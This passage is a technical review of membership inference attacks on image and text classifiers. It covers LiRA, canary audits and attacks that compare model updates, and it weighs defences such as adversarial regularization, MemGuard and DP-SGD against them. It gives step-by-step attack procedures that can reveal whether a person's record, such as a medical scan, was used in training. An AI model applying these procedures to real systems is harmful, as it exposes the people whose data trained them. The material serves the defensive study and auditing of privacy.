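The two CIFAR-100 rows differ widely. The benchmark in *Membership-Doctor* averages over four network architectures and gives the attacker a shadow model with the same defence as the target. Adversarial regularization lowered the best attack's score by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by about one point on two sets of photographs of places, with 20 and 40 classes. With 60 classes or more, it made essentially no difference.

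The benchmark's explanation is that more classes leave fewer reference records for each. The reference set always had 10,000 images, which gave 1,000 per class for CIFAR-10 but only 100 for CIFAR-100, so the discriminator had less chance to learn what non-members of each CIFAR-100 class look like. This may be part of the reason, but the training accuracies suggest a simpler one, that the penalty was too weak to stop the classifiers from fitting the training data completely. On five of the six datasets, the defended classifiers still labelled 100% of their members correctly. The default $\lambda$ was 1, while Nasr and colleagues had used 6 for CIFAR-100. The benchmark also tried values up to 20, and in most cases DP-SGD and a defence called MixupMMD still reduced leakage the most.

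MixupMMD has much the same goal but doesn't use an opponent. It trains the classifier on blended images and penalises a fixed statistical distance between its outputs on members and on reference records. On CIFAR-10, it brought the best attack down to 72.2%, compared with 77.1% for adversarial regularization. It was judged the best defence overall in the benchmark, but its average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 50.8%, so a defender would give up a lot of accuracy for that five-point difference.

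*Diffence* (2023) reports better results for adversarial regularization. On average over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, the method lowered the best attack's score from 77.7% to 58.9% and reduced test accuracy by 5.5 points. MemGuard did not reduce test accuracy, but the best attack still scored 68.2%. These tests exclude label-only attacks, which overstates MemGuard's protection more than that of adversarial regularization.

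Across these results, adversarial regularization reduced attack accuracy to between 57% and 61% wherever it lowered test accuracy by at least four points. Where test accuracy fell less, attack accuracy also fell less. Early stopping also trades test accuracy for protection against the attack, and at about the same rate on the two datasets where Song and Mittal compared the two defences directly.

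New tests of the method seem rare in 2025 and 2026. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) mentions it among several heuristic defences whose changes to training depend too much on the dataset to be easily analysed in theory.

Confidence masking also occurs in defences newer than those that gave rise to the term. *Diffence* uses an image generator to rebuild each submitted image before classifying it, and keeps only rebuilt versions that get the original label. It leaves label-only attacks to other defences, on the grounds that these attacks are usually weaker. In one test on CIFAR-100, adding Diffence to HAMP, a defence that trains the classifier to be less confident about its members, lowered the best attack's accuracy from 65.9% to 61.5%. The classifier's training accuracy was 78.6% and its test accuracy 55.6%, so the gap attack, which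 needs only the predicted labels, would also be right 61.5% of the time. Diffence had reduced the leakage from the scores to this level but left the leakage from the labels unchanged.

These attack accuracies are all lower bounds, and probably loose ones for attackers with a lot of compute. *TabPATE* (2026) compares simple thresholds with LiRA, which judges each record against models trained with and without it, though in a different setting where the target model learns from tabular records placed in its prompt. Over five datasets, LiRA had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.55 for the best threshold and 0.47, which is below chance, for modified entropy. But LiRA requires much more computation. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, compared with seven minutes for the target classifier. Song and Mittal's thresholds need only one shadow model,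 so almost any attacker could defeat a defence that fails against them.

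## Leakage of the most exposed records, and the comparison with differential privacy

An attack's accuracy can be near 50% even when one person has no protection. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It reveals only whether one particular record is in the training set, outputting 1 if it is and 0 if it is not.

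Suppose a hospital applied this defence to the records of 10,000 patients. An attacker trying to tell those patients from 10,000 other people would be certain about one patient and have to guess about everyone else, for an expected accuracy of 50.0025%. Adding more patients would bring the accuracy closer to 50% without protecting the patient whom the defence exposes.

### Counting only confident identifications

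*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have an overall accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

They recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). The tester sets the attack's threshold so that it flags at most, say, 0.1% of non-members as members, then measures the share of members it flags. Random guessing would flag 0.1% of members.

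By this measure, some attacks with respectable accuracy fail completely. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 92% test accuracy and attacked it by flagging every image with a low loss. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Many images are so easy that any decent classifier gives them a low loss, whether or not it trained on them.

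### The likelihood ratio attack

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) deals with this by judging each record against its own history. Carlini and colleagues run it as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of the available data, so that about half of them include the record in question.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the record and converts the probability $p$ of the true class to $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This scale makes the values roughly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
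3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target classifier, computes its value $\phi$, and takes the ratio

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

A large ratio means that the target treats the record as models that trained on it do.

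For example, suppose the target gives a probability of 0.95 to the assigned label of each of two photographs. Then $\phi$ is about 3 for both, and a loss threshold would treat them alike. One is an ordinary frog, for which the shadow models average 5 when trained with the photograph and 4 without it. The other is mislabelled, and its averages are 3 and −2. If every standard deviation is 1, the ratio is 0.22 for the frog and about 270,000 for the mislabelled photograph.

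The Gaussians also let the attacker estimate very rare values, such as those that would occur once in a thousand times. Simple counting can't do this with only 128 models trained without the record.

LiRA's advantage over earlier attacks is much larger at low FPR than in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the modified-entropy attack of Song and Mittal was right 59.5% of the time and LiRA 63.8%. At 0.1% FPR, the modified-entropy attack found 0.1% of the members, no better than chance, while LiRA found 8.4%. At the same FPR on CIFAR-100, they found 1.4% and 27.6%. Results from the simple thresholds that raised the measured leakage of adversarial regularization are therefore very weak evidence about whether an attacker could identify anyone with confidence.

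### One image and 20,000 models

TPR at low FPR is still an average over all the records if the tester pools them. The "name and shame" defence would pass this test too, because exposing one patient in 10,000 raises the TPR by only 0.01 percentage points.

To measure the risk to individual records, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They took 64 as shadow models and attacked the rest with LiRA. Pooling all the images for each classifier gave an average TPR of about 4% at 0.1% FPR. They also measured how often the attack was right about each image across the classifiers, and found a TPR of 99.9% for the most exposed image.

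If that image were somebody's medical scan, the attacker would correctly identify 999 of every 1,000 classifiers trained on it, and would wrongly flag only one of every 1,000 trained without it. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land).

Jebreel and Sánchez give two reasons for caution about what an outside attacker could do with such results. First, the records that LiRA flags at a very low FPR change a good deal from one training run to the next, although its ranking of records is steadier. Second, testers usually set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members, which an outsider cannot do. When they set it from shadow models instead and assumed that at most 10% of candidate records were members, precision often fell substantially. The first objection does not apply to the most exposed image,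 since the attack was repeated on thousands of classifiers and succeeded on nearly all of them. The second still matters for a real attacker, but less for a defender who wants to know what the classifier reveals.

### Canaries

Nobody can train 20,000 classifiers for every defence. Aerni and colleagues therefore use canaries, records placed in the training data to stand in for the most exposed ones:

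1. They choose 500 CIFAR-10 images and, for most defences, give each a random wrong label.
2. They train 64 models with the defence. Each canary goes into a random half of them, and the other 49,500 training images go into all of them.
3. They attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. They pool the results for the canaries alone and report the TPR at 0.1% FPR.

This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. On undefended models, the mislabelled canaries gave nearly the same result as the single most exposed image. Using the 500 most exposed natural images would have given a TPR of only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

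A mislabelled image works well as a canary because a model that has memorised it returns the wrong label, while one that has never seen it returns the right one. The canaries also have to differ from one another. If the training set contained hundreds of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and none of those images would stand out.

The attacker in this test knows nearly all of the training data. To see whether this strong assumption affected the results, Aerni and colleagues also varied which of the other images each model trained on, and found that this made little difference.

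### Five defences under the canary test

Aerni and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10, one of them in two versions. If a defence had privacy settings, they tuned these for as much protection as possible while keeping test accuracy at 88% or higher. The second-to-last column shows TPR at 0.1% FPR for standard LiRA on ordinary records, and the last column shows it for an adapted attack on canaries.

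| Defence | Method | Test accuracy | Ordinary records | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | Trains for less confident answers, then returns random scores in the original order | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Pushes the loss back up when a batch's average falls too low | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Relabels each member using sub-models that did not train on it | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
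| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns image features without labels | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | The same, with a different training method | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | Trains the released model only on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |

Of these defences, data-free distillation looks the safest on ordinary records but is the second worst on canaries. It is appealing because the released model is never trained on real images. However, the synthetic images it learns from are labelled by a model trained on the private ones, and the labels evidently carry enough information about the private images for LiRA to find most of the canaries. RelaxLoss controls the average loss over each batch, so a few records can still be badly exposed.

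HAMP hides the scores but keeps the order of the classes, so Aerni and colleagues used a label-only attack with 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image. This attack was nearly three times as successful as LiRA on ordinary records. HAMP has the lowest canary figure in the table, but this may partly reflect a weak attack. When they removed the random scores and ran LiRA on the underlying model, LiRA found more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack.

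SELENA needed different canaries because its sub-models reveal nothing about a member when queried on that member alone, but can leak information about it through a similar image. Suppose the training set contains a cat labelled "dog" and a nearly identical second photograph. SELENA relabels the second photograph using sub-models trained on the first, which may predict "dog". The final classifier then learns the wrong label. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%, and adding near-duplicates raised it to 52.7%. The figure stayed close to 50% because the duplicate was in the training set only half of the time. With the duplicates always present, it rose to 99.7%. Aerni and colleagues found near-duplicates with different labels in CIFAR-10 itself, though no pair in which both labels were wrong.

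The self-supervised models do not use labels while learning features, so mislabelling an image does not expose it. Unusual images from another dataset were exposed. The attack on these models had access to the network's internal features, so the figures for these models are hard to compare with those for the other models.

### What LiRA finds behind adversarial regularization

Aerni and colleagues left out adversarial regularization, MemGuard and the 2020 purifier because earlier work had already circumvented them. However, that work measured the attacks' average success. Carlini and colleagues listed as an open question whether adversarial regularization and MemGuard could stop an attacker from confidently identifying a few members.

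The most direct evidence comes from Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023), in *MIST*, who used both defences as baselines for their own. They report the ratio of TPR to FPR, which converts to the following TPRs at 0.1% FPR:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Shadow-model attack network | LiRA | Optimised queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, undefended | 69.6% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, adversarial regularization | 71.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 13.5% |
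| CIFAR-100, AlexNet, undefended | 30.5% | 9.4% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet, adversarial regularization | 32.2% | 3.8% | 24.7% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, undefended | 53.0% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, adversarial regularization | 44.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The last column shows an attack that alters each image until shadow models trained with and without the original respond as differently as possible.

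On the CIFAR-100 AlexNet, the defence was fitted to one kind of attack. It cut the TPR of the shadow-model attack network, the attack most like its auxiliary opponent, by more than half, but LiRA found more members than before. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced LiRA's success, but it reduced that of the optimised queries much less.

In both AlexNet experiments, the defended classifier still labelled about 98% of its training images correctly, so the penalty had hardly restrained it. The penalty restrained ResNet-18 more, lowering its training accuracy to 54.9% and its test accuracy by 8.5 points, and all three attacks found 1% of members or fewer. Adversarial regularization can therefore protect ordinary records from confident identification, at least when it lowers test accuracy this much.

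The defence did little for the 1,000 images that Li and colleagues identified as most exposed without it. At 1% FPR, the best attack on the CIFAR-100 AlexNet found 73.9% of them without the defence and 83.3% with it. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.7% and 27.7%. Two of the corresponding figures for all records appear to be swapped, since one of them implies that LiRA finds fewer members when it is allowed ten times as many false positives.

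Their results for other classifiers are less informative. Training failed to converge for one, and test accuracy on Purchase100 fell from 90.2% to 36.4%, far below what others have achieved with this defence. On Texas100, LiRA found only 0.13% of the undefended classifier's members, whereas Carlini and colleagues had found 33.2% of the members in their own experiment. Because the attack was so weak even without the defence, a low TPR for the defended classifier is not evidence that the defence works.

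MemGuard did not stop LiRA either. The TPR fell from 5.0% to 3.8% on the CIFAR-10 AlexNet and rose from 17.2% to 21.9% on the CIFAR-100 AlexNet. The optimised attack took too long to run because MemGuard searches for noise at every query.

The newest canary audit also omits defences with an auxiliary opponent. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, tested undefended models, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD on three image datasets. Instead of training shadow models as LiRA does, they queried the target model on similar images. If the model has much higher confidence on an image than on its neighbours, the image was probably in the training set. The neighbours come from the test set or an image generator, and must be similar enough to the original to be informative but not so similar that memorising it also affects the model's confidence on them.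 This attack substantially outperformed an earlier one that also needs only one model, though Rita and colleagues report the best result over many generator settings. An owner who has saved early versions of the model can improve the attack further by querying them on the neighbours. A defender could use this method to audit an adversarially regularized classifier without training dozens more.

### Differential privacy and its bound

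Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, give the standard definition of differential privacy's limit on the effect of any one record. A randomised training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of possible results,

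$$\Pr[M(D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in R]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

To get a bound on membership inference, let $D$ contain the record and $D'$ omit it, and let $R$ be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to say "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR for this record, and the one on the right is its FPR:

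$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

At 0.1% FPR and with a negligible $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits the TPR to about 0.27%, and an $\varepsilon$ of 4 limits it to 5.5%. At $\varepsilon=8$ the limit is almost 300%, so it has no effect. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, but it still allows a TPR of 99.97% at $\varepsilon=8$.

The bound holds even for attacks that nobody has invented because it makes no assumption about how the attacker decides. Any attack, however many queries or shadow models it uses, classifies a record as "member" for some trained models and "non-member" for others. This divides the possible training results into two sets, and the definition of differential privacy covers every such set. It also covers every dataset, so the bound still holds if the attacker knows all the other records. An auxiliary opponent tests only one such division,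 or a sequence of them as it trains.

The "name and shame" defence does not satisfy the definition. It always outputs 1 if the named record is present and never does if the record is absent, so the inequality requires $1\le e^{\varepsilon}\times 0+\delta$. For any $\varepsilon$, this holds only if $\delta$ is 1, which would guarantee nothing.

The differential privacy guarantee concerns a single record, so a person with several photographs in the training set gets weaker protection. Resemblance between a person's photographs can also distort the measured results of an attack, so *DIME* (2026), which tests an attack on image generators, keeps all of each person's photographs on the same side of the member/non-member split.

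### Training with clipped and noised gradients

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Each step of training changes as follows:

1. The defender draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each record in it.
2. The defender shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to that length.
3. The defender adds the gradients together, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and updates the model with the result.

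Clipping limits how far any record can move the model in one step, and the noise obscures the movement that remains. The defender then calculates the total $\varepsilon$ from the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

Adding enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee often makes a classifier much less accurate. When Khalil and colleagues trained on Purchase100 with $\varepsilon=2.38$, test accuracy fell from 87.5% to 61.2% and training took about three times as long. Their attack had an AUC of 0.504 against this model and 0.509 against one trained with strong L2 regularization, which had a test accuracy of 76.2%. The differentially private model was therefore 15 points less accurate, with almost no measured benefit against these simple attacks, though L2 regularization gives no formal guarantee against other attacks.

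Part of the gap between the guaranteed limit on attack accuracy and the measured accuracy comes from calculating the limit loosely. Mahloujifar and colleagues considered a DP-SGD run with $\varepsilon=4$. Converting $\varepsilon$ into a limit on attack accuracy, as earlier work had done, gives about 98.5%. Analysing the noise directly lowers the limit to about 68%. This limit applies to any record the attacker chooses, including the highly exposed records that a measured average can obscure.

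### DP-SGD with almost no guarantee

A defender willing to accept a defence with no formal guarantee can also use DP-SGD with very little noise. Aerni and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they required DP-SGD to have a reasonably small $\varepsilon$, which made its classifier much less accurate than those trained with the new defences. They instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, using recent improvements such as averaging each record's gradient over several altered copies of the record. The table gives TPR at 0.1% FPR.

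| DP-SGD setting | Test accuracy | Ordinary records | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| High accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The first setting was slightly more accurate than HAMP, the best of the other defences on canaries, and leaked about a tenth as much. Its $\varepsilon$ was above 3,000, and the second setting's was above $10^8$. In both cases the bound allows a TPR of practically 100%, so the low figures are experimental results, like those for the other defences, and a better attack could raise them. Aerni and colleagues tried three kinds of canary and knew of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that did better than LiRA.

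Clipping probably explains much of the protection. Unusual records tend to produce the largest gradients, so clipping limits them most. Carlini and colleagues found that clipping without any noise already weakened LiRA significantly. Adding a little noise made LiRA no better than chance, though their simple networks then had test accuracies below 80%. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports a similar result for a larger network, where LiRA's TPR was 0.13% at 0.1% FPR. In *DIME*, DP-SGD brought five attacks on a generator of face images close to chance at $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 4 and 10. The paper calls this a complete defence, but it measured the attacks' average accuracy over ordinary photographs, so a few photographs could still be exposed.

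Li and colleagues disagree that DP-SGD is the best choice. Their defence, MIST, trains several copies of a model on different parts of the data, makes each copy's outputs on its own records more like those of the other copies, and averages the copies. At about 70% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the optimised attack identified 2.2% of members with MIST and 10.4% with DP-SGD. MIST also did better on the 1,000 most exposed images. However, they combined MIST with training on blended images, which reduces leakage by itself, and they did not plant canaries. SELENA's near-duplicates suggest that a defence built from several models may need canaries designed for it.

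### Whether accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation

The third DP-SGD setting was 0.7 points more accurate than the second, but its canary TPR was 63.2%, compared with 9.5% for the second. Aerni and colleagues suspect that, without public data, no defence can both reach very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 and protect the most exposed records.

Vitaly Feldman argued in a 2020 theoretical paper that memorising rare training examples can make a classifier more accurate on new data. Many datasets contain a long tail of rare cases, each with perhaps one example in the training set, and new data contain other examples of the same cases. A classifier that learns only the common patterns will get these wrong, while one that memorises the single training example has a chance of getting them right. But its answer on that example then depends on whether the example was in the training set, and the LiRA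 attack detects this dependence.

Mislabelled canaries are a slightly awkward illustration, because memorising a wrong label does not improve accuracy on new data. In principle, a classifier could ignore every wrong label and still memorise the useful rare cases, but during training it can be hard to tell a boat mislabelled "truck" from a truck that looks like a boat. The self-supervised models did ignore wrong labels, giving the mislabelled canaries their assigned label only 1.3% of the time, but they memorised unusual images instead.

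Evidence on the link between accuracy and leakage is mixed. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Carlini and colleagues trained, the more accurate ones were generally more exposed. But Jebreel and Sánchez found that standard measures against overfitting weakened LiRA without reducing accuracy. This suggests that many classifiers leak more than their accuracy requires, although the finding concerns ordinary records, for which Feldman's argument matters least. The same study found that starting from a model trained on a large public dataset weakened LiRA further while improving accuracy. This fits Feldman's argument, since public data can supply other examples of a case that is rare in the private set.

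SELENA had higher accuracy than the third setting and a lower canary TPR of 52.7%, but the TPR stayed near 50% because duplicates were included at random. When the duplicates were always present, the attack identified almost every canary, so the lower TPR is not good evidence that a defence can do better than DP-SGD.

A defender also cannot stop this leakage simply by deleting the rare cases. Li and colleagues calculated that removing the 1,000 most exposed images from the CIFAR-100 training set should lower LiRA's TPR at 1% FPR from 25.7% to 20.7%. When they removed the images, it rose to 26.5%, probably because other images had become the outliers.

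## Retraining the defence after the attacker adapts

A defender who learns of a new attack can train the defence against it. Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier with adversarial regularization:

1. The hospital trains the classifier until its one discriminator does no better than chance, and releases it.
2. An attacker reads about the defence, trains a shadow model with the same kind of discriminator, and fits a new attack to the shadow model's outputs.
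3. The hospital hears of the attack and trains its own copy on the released classifier, whose true members it knows.
4. The hospital adds this copy as a second opponent, keeps the first one, and trains the classifier again.
5. The hospital releases the new version, and the attacker returns to step 2.

With opponents $h_1,\dots,h_k$, the new objective is

$$\min_f \Bigl( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_{i}\,\max_{h_i} G_{f,D,D'}(h_i) \Bigr).$$

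The old opponent has to stay, or the classifier could reopen the leak that it had closed.

Retraining against a new opponent can repair a weakness in the defence. In the earlier example, members always scored 0.8 and non-members scored 0.6 or 1.0, which a logistic discriminator could not exploit. A new opponent that detects scores near 0.8 gives the classifier a gradient that pushes members scoring slightly above 0.8 upwards and those slightly below downwards. If half of them end at 1.0 and half at 0.6, no attack that uses only that score can work. An attacker can still use another signal, such as the second-largest probability or the response to an altered record, and the defence then has to be retrained again.

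### The parallel with hiding personal attributes

Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict whether a tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative, while an opponent tried to recover the author's race. The opponent failed, but a new classifier trained afterwards succeeded. The dataset's race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.

The result was worse on a task where the network predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user. A new classifier recovered race 71.5% of the time without the defence and 63.1% with it, although the opponent's accuracy had again ended near chance.

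Elazar and Goldberg also varied the number of opponents, each starting from different random weights. They repeated the test with skewed training data, in which race and sentiment were correlated. Chance is 50% throughout:

| Opponents | Sentiment accuracy, balanced data | Race recovered, balanced data | Sentiment accuracy, skewed data | Race recovered, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
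| One | 64.7% | 56.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Two | 62.4% | 57.4% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Three | 66.5% | 56.5% | 73.6% | 67.9% |
| Five | 63.8% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |

Adding an opponent did not reliably help. On the skewed data, adding a second opponent lowered sentiment accuracy by 6.2 points and raised the new classifier's success rate at recovering race by ten points. Five opponents gave the best protection in both settings, but on the skewed data their protection was only two points better than a single opponent's, and sentiment accuracy was 5.3 points lower.

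Elazar and Goldberg added the opponents' losses, which is part of the problem. Five identical opponents then have the same effect as one opponent with five times the weight. A single opponent with a weight of 5 left accuracy on the sentiment task at 50%, which may explain why training failed with ten opponents. Averaging the losses, or using only the strongest opponent's loss, avoids this multiplication. Training against the opponents still conflicts with the main task whenever they rely on information that it needs.

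To find which tweets still revealed information about their authors, Elazar and Goldberg trained ten new attackers and collected the tweets that at least nine classified correctly. These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Training may not have updated the representations of rare words often enough to remove the signal. Unusual records cause a similar problem for membership opponents, which measure average success.

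### Later attempts with more varied opponents

Opponents that differ only in their starting weights may all learn the same thing. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) added a penalty for overlap between the opponents' internal representations, so that each would rely on different evidence. They tested this on tweets from the same source.

Training against opponents made the classifier's predictions fairer. Without a defence, the rate at which it recognised positive examples differed by 31.8 percentage points between the two dialect groups. One opponent cut the difference to 13.0 points, and three varied opponents cut it to 8.4. But a new linear classifier could still recover race from the classifier's final hidden layer 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% without a defence. From the final output, it recovered race 61.1% of the time, down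 from 70.1%.

Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested gives meaningful privacy, partly because a large pretrained part of the network stayed fixed. For a membership defence, the difference between the two layers matters most if the attacker obtains the weights. If a defence is trained against an opponent that receives only the confidence vector, there is little reason to expect it to protect the layers before that vector.

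*BLIND* (2022), which tries to remove bias without using demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical for its task. It cites later methods that remove attributes more effectively.

The problem persists in recent work on medical images. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried to hide patients' sex in a network that diagnoses chest X-rays, with eight opponent strengths and five random seeds. New classifiers still recovered sex with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for undefended networks in their other experiments.

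Training against several opponents worked better in a smaller exploratory test. In three configurations, the AUC for recovering sex ranged from 0.52 to 0.77, while the AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.84 to between 0.81 and 0.83. Compressing the representation may explain some of the improvement, since compression without an opponent lowered the AUC for sex to between 0.55 and 0.80. Parikh and colleagues ran this comparison with only one seed and warn against generalising about the methods.

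### Restarting the opponent

An opponent can settle into a poor strategy, and the defence can then learn to beat that strategy alone. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, call this "attacker overfitting". They train a filter that alters video so that a computer can recognise what people are doing but not who they are. Their remedy is to restart the opponent during training:

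1. Replace the opponent's weights with random ones.
2. Freeze the filter and the action-recognition network.
3. Train the new opponent on the filtered video until it predicts identity well.
4. Unfreeze everything and resume the contest.

The filter also trains with several opponents at once. At each step, it trains against whichever opponent is most confident, while all of them keep learning. This suits the cycle of attack and repair, because the filter returns to training against an old opponent if that opponent's attack starts to work.

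An earlier version of this work, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2018), tested the approach on videos of 13 pairs of actors. Restarting the opponents and adding more of them each improved the balance between privacy and action recognition. The best configuration, with 18 opponents restarted every 100 training steps, gave 82.3% accuracy in action recognition. The strongest of ten new attackers still identified the actor pair 41.8% of the time, compared with over 98% on the original video. Random guessing among 13 equally common pairs would be right 7.7% of the time.

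The opponents were all versions of one small image network, while the new attackers included larger networks of other kinds, so the test varied more than the random weights. The filter kept much of its effect, but the people in the videos were still far from anonymous.

Elazar and Goldberg had also tried resetting their opponent at regular intervals, without any improvement. The outcomes may differ because step 3 lets the new opponent become strong before the defence resumes training. The tasks and networks also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot establish whether step 3 is the reason.

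### Attacks that use only labels

Attacks that use only predicted labels are hard to add as opponents, because the defence learns from an opponent's gradient and a predicted label changes only in jumps. Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.35. Lowering the first figure to 0.44 leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker receives the same input. The derivative is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the classifier.

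The defender can train against a smooth substitute instead, such as the probability of the true class. But a classifier that does well against the substitute can still be vulnerable to the actual attack. For example, it might lower the probabilities it assigns to members' true classes from 0.98 to 0.70 without changing any predicted labels, which would leave the gap attack as accurate as before. To approximate attacks that alter the record, the defender could show the opponent the classifier's outputs for many altered copies of each record, but this requires evaluating the classifier on every copy.

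Retraining a filter that preserves the predicted label cannot help against these attacks. The defender has to retrain the classifier or change labels deliberately, as Yang, Wang and colleagues did with a lookup table alongside their purifier.

### Releases that nobody can recall

If the hospital published its classifier, the attacker may have kept a copy of the weights and can try every later attack on it with unlimited queries. If the hospital only answered queries, it can switch off the old version, but the attacker may have saved the answers. A patient can't change whether their record was in the training set the way they could change a leaked password, so an old confidence vector stays informative for as long as membership is sensitive.

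Retraining can leak more information, because the attacker can compare releases. Suppose each release gives every record a score of 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, whether or not the record is a member, so neither release reveals membership by itself. Suppose also that a member always gets the same score in both releases, while a non-member's two scores are independent. An attacker who calls a record a member when its scores match is right about every member and half of the non-members, or 75% of the time if the two groups are the same size.

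The hospital could prevent this by training the new discriminator on both releases' outputs together. The pair would still leak at least as much as the old release alone, because an attacker can always ignore the new one. The same concern applies to MemGuard, because a retrained version may add different noise to the same record, and an attacker who saved the old answer would have both answers.

Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, studied releases whose training data had grown. They illustrate the danger with averages. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a certain condition, and the hospital publishes the average, 0.3. It then adds ten patients and publishes a new average of 0.30297. Anyone who knows both totals can calculate

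$$\frac{1010\times 0.30297-1000\times 0.3}{10}\approx 0.6,$$

so six of the ten new patients have the condition. With enough such averages, an attacker can test whether a particular person is one of the ten, which is much easier than finding one person among 1,010.

Jagielski and colleagues' attack on classifiers queries the model from before and after an update with the same record, calculates a score such as the loss for each version, and takes the difference or the ratio. A large fall in the loss suggests that the record was added to the training set in the update. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images of clothing and updated it with ten more. The best attack on the updated version alone identified the new images with 52% accuracy, and comparing the versions raised this to 79%. With 320 new images, the comparison was 70% accurate. These attacks set their threshold using a batch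 of candidates, half of which were new members, which is a generous assumption.

With several updates, the attack can also estimate when a record joined. For a hospital, that could reveal roughly when a patient fell ill.

A defender who retrains only to strengthen the defence might keep the training set unchanged, a case these experiments do not measure. In practice, a new release is a natural time to add recent records or move some members into a larger reference set, and either change gives the attacker a difference to look for. Leakage also depends on how the defender updates the model. Jagielski and colleagues found less leakage from continuing training on the whole dataset than from using only the new records when the additions were small, but the reverse when they were larger.

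They also prove that an attacker who knows only whether each version labelled the record correctly gains nothing from the older version. The proof assumes that the older version performs equally well on the new members and other unseen records. This assumption is reasonable for records added later, but it fails when both versions were trained on the same members. A hospital that re-releases a classifier trained on the same patients' records therefore cannot rely on this result.

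### Replacing a filter or the whole classifier

The cost of another cycle depends on what the defender has to retrain. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared four defences, with the undefended classifier's own training and prediction times set to 1:

| Defence | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier, 2022 version | 0.42 | 18.06 |
| MemGuard | 1.78 | 7,603 |
| Adversarial regularization | 11.87 | 1.02 |
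| SELENA | 22.42 | 1.01 |

The purifier's training figure covers only the filter, since the classifier is unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the classifier took 3.18 hours to train and the purifier another 1.34. At the ratio in the table, adversarial regularization would take about 38 hours. Nasr and colleagues found much smaller increases, between two and six times the undefended training time, so the ratio depends heavily on the network and the settings.

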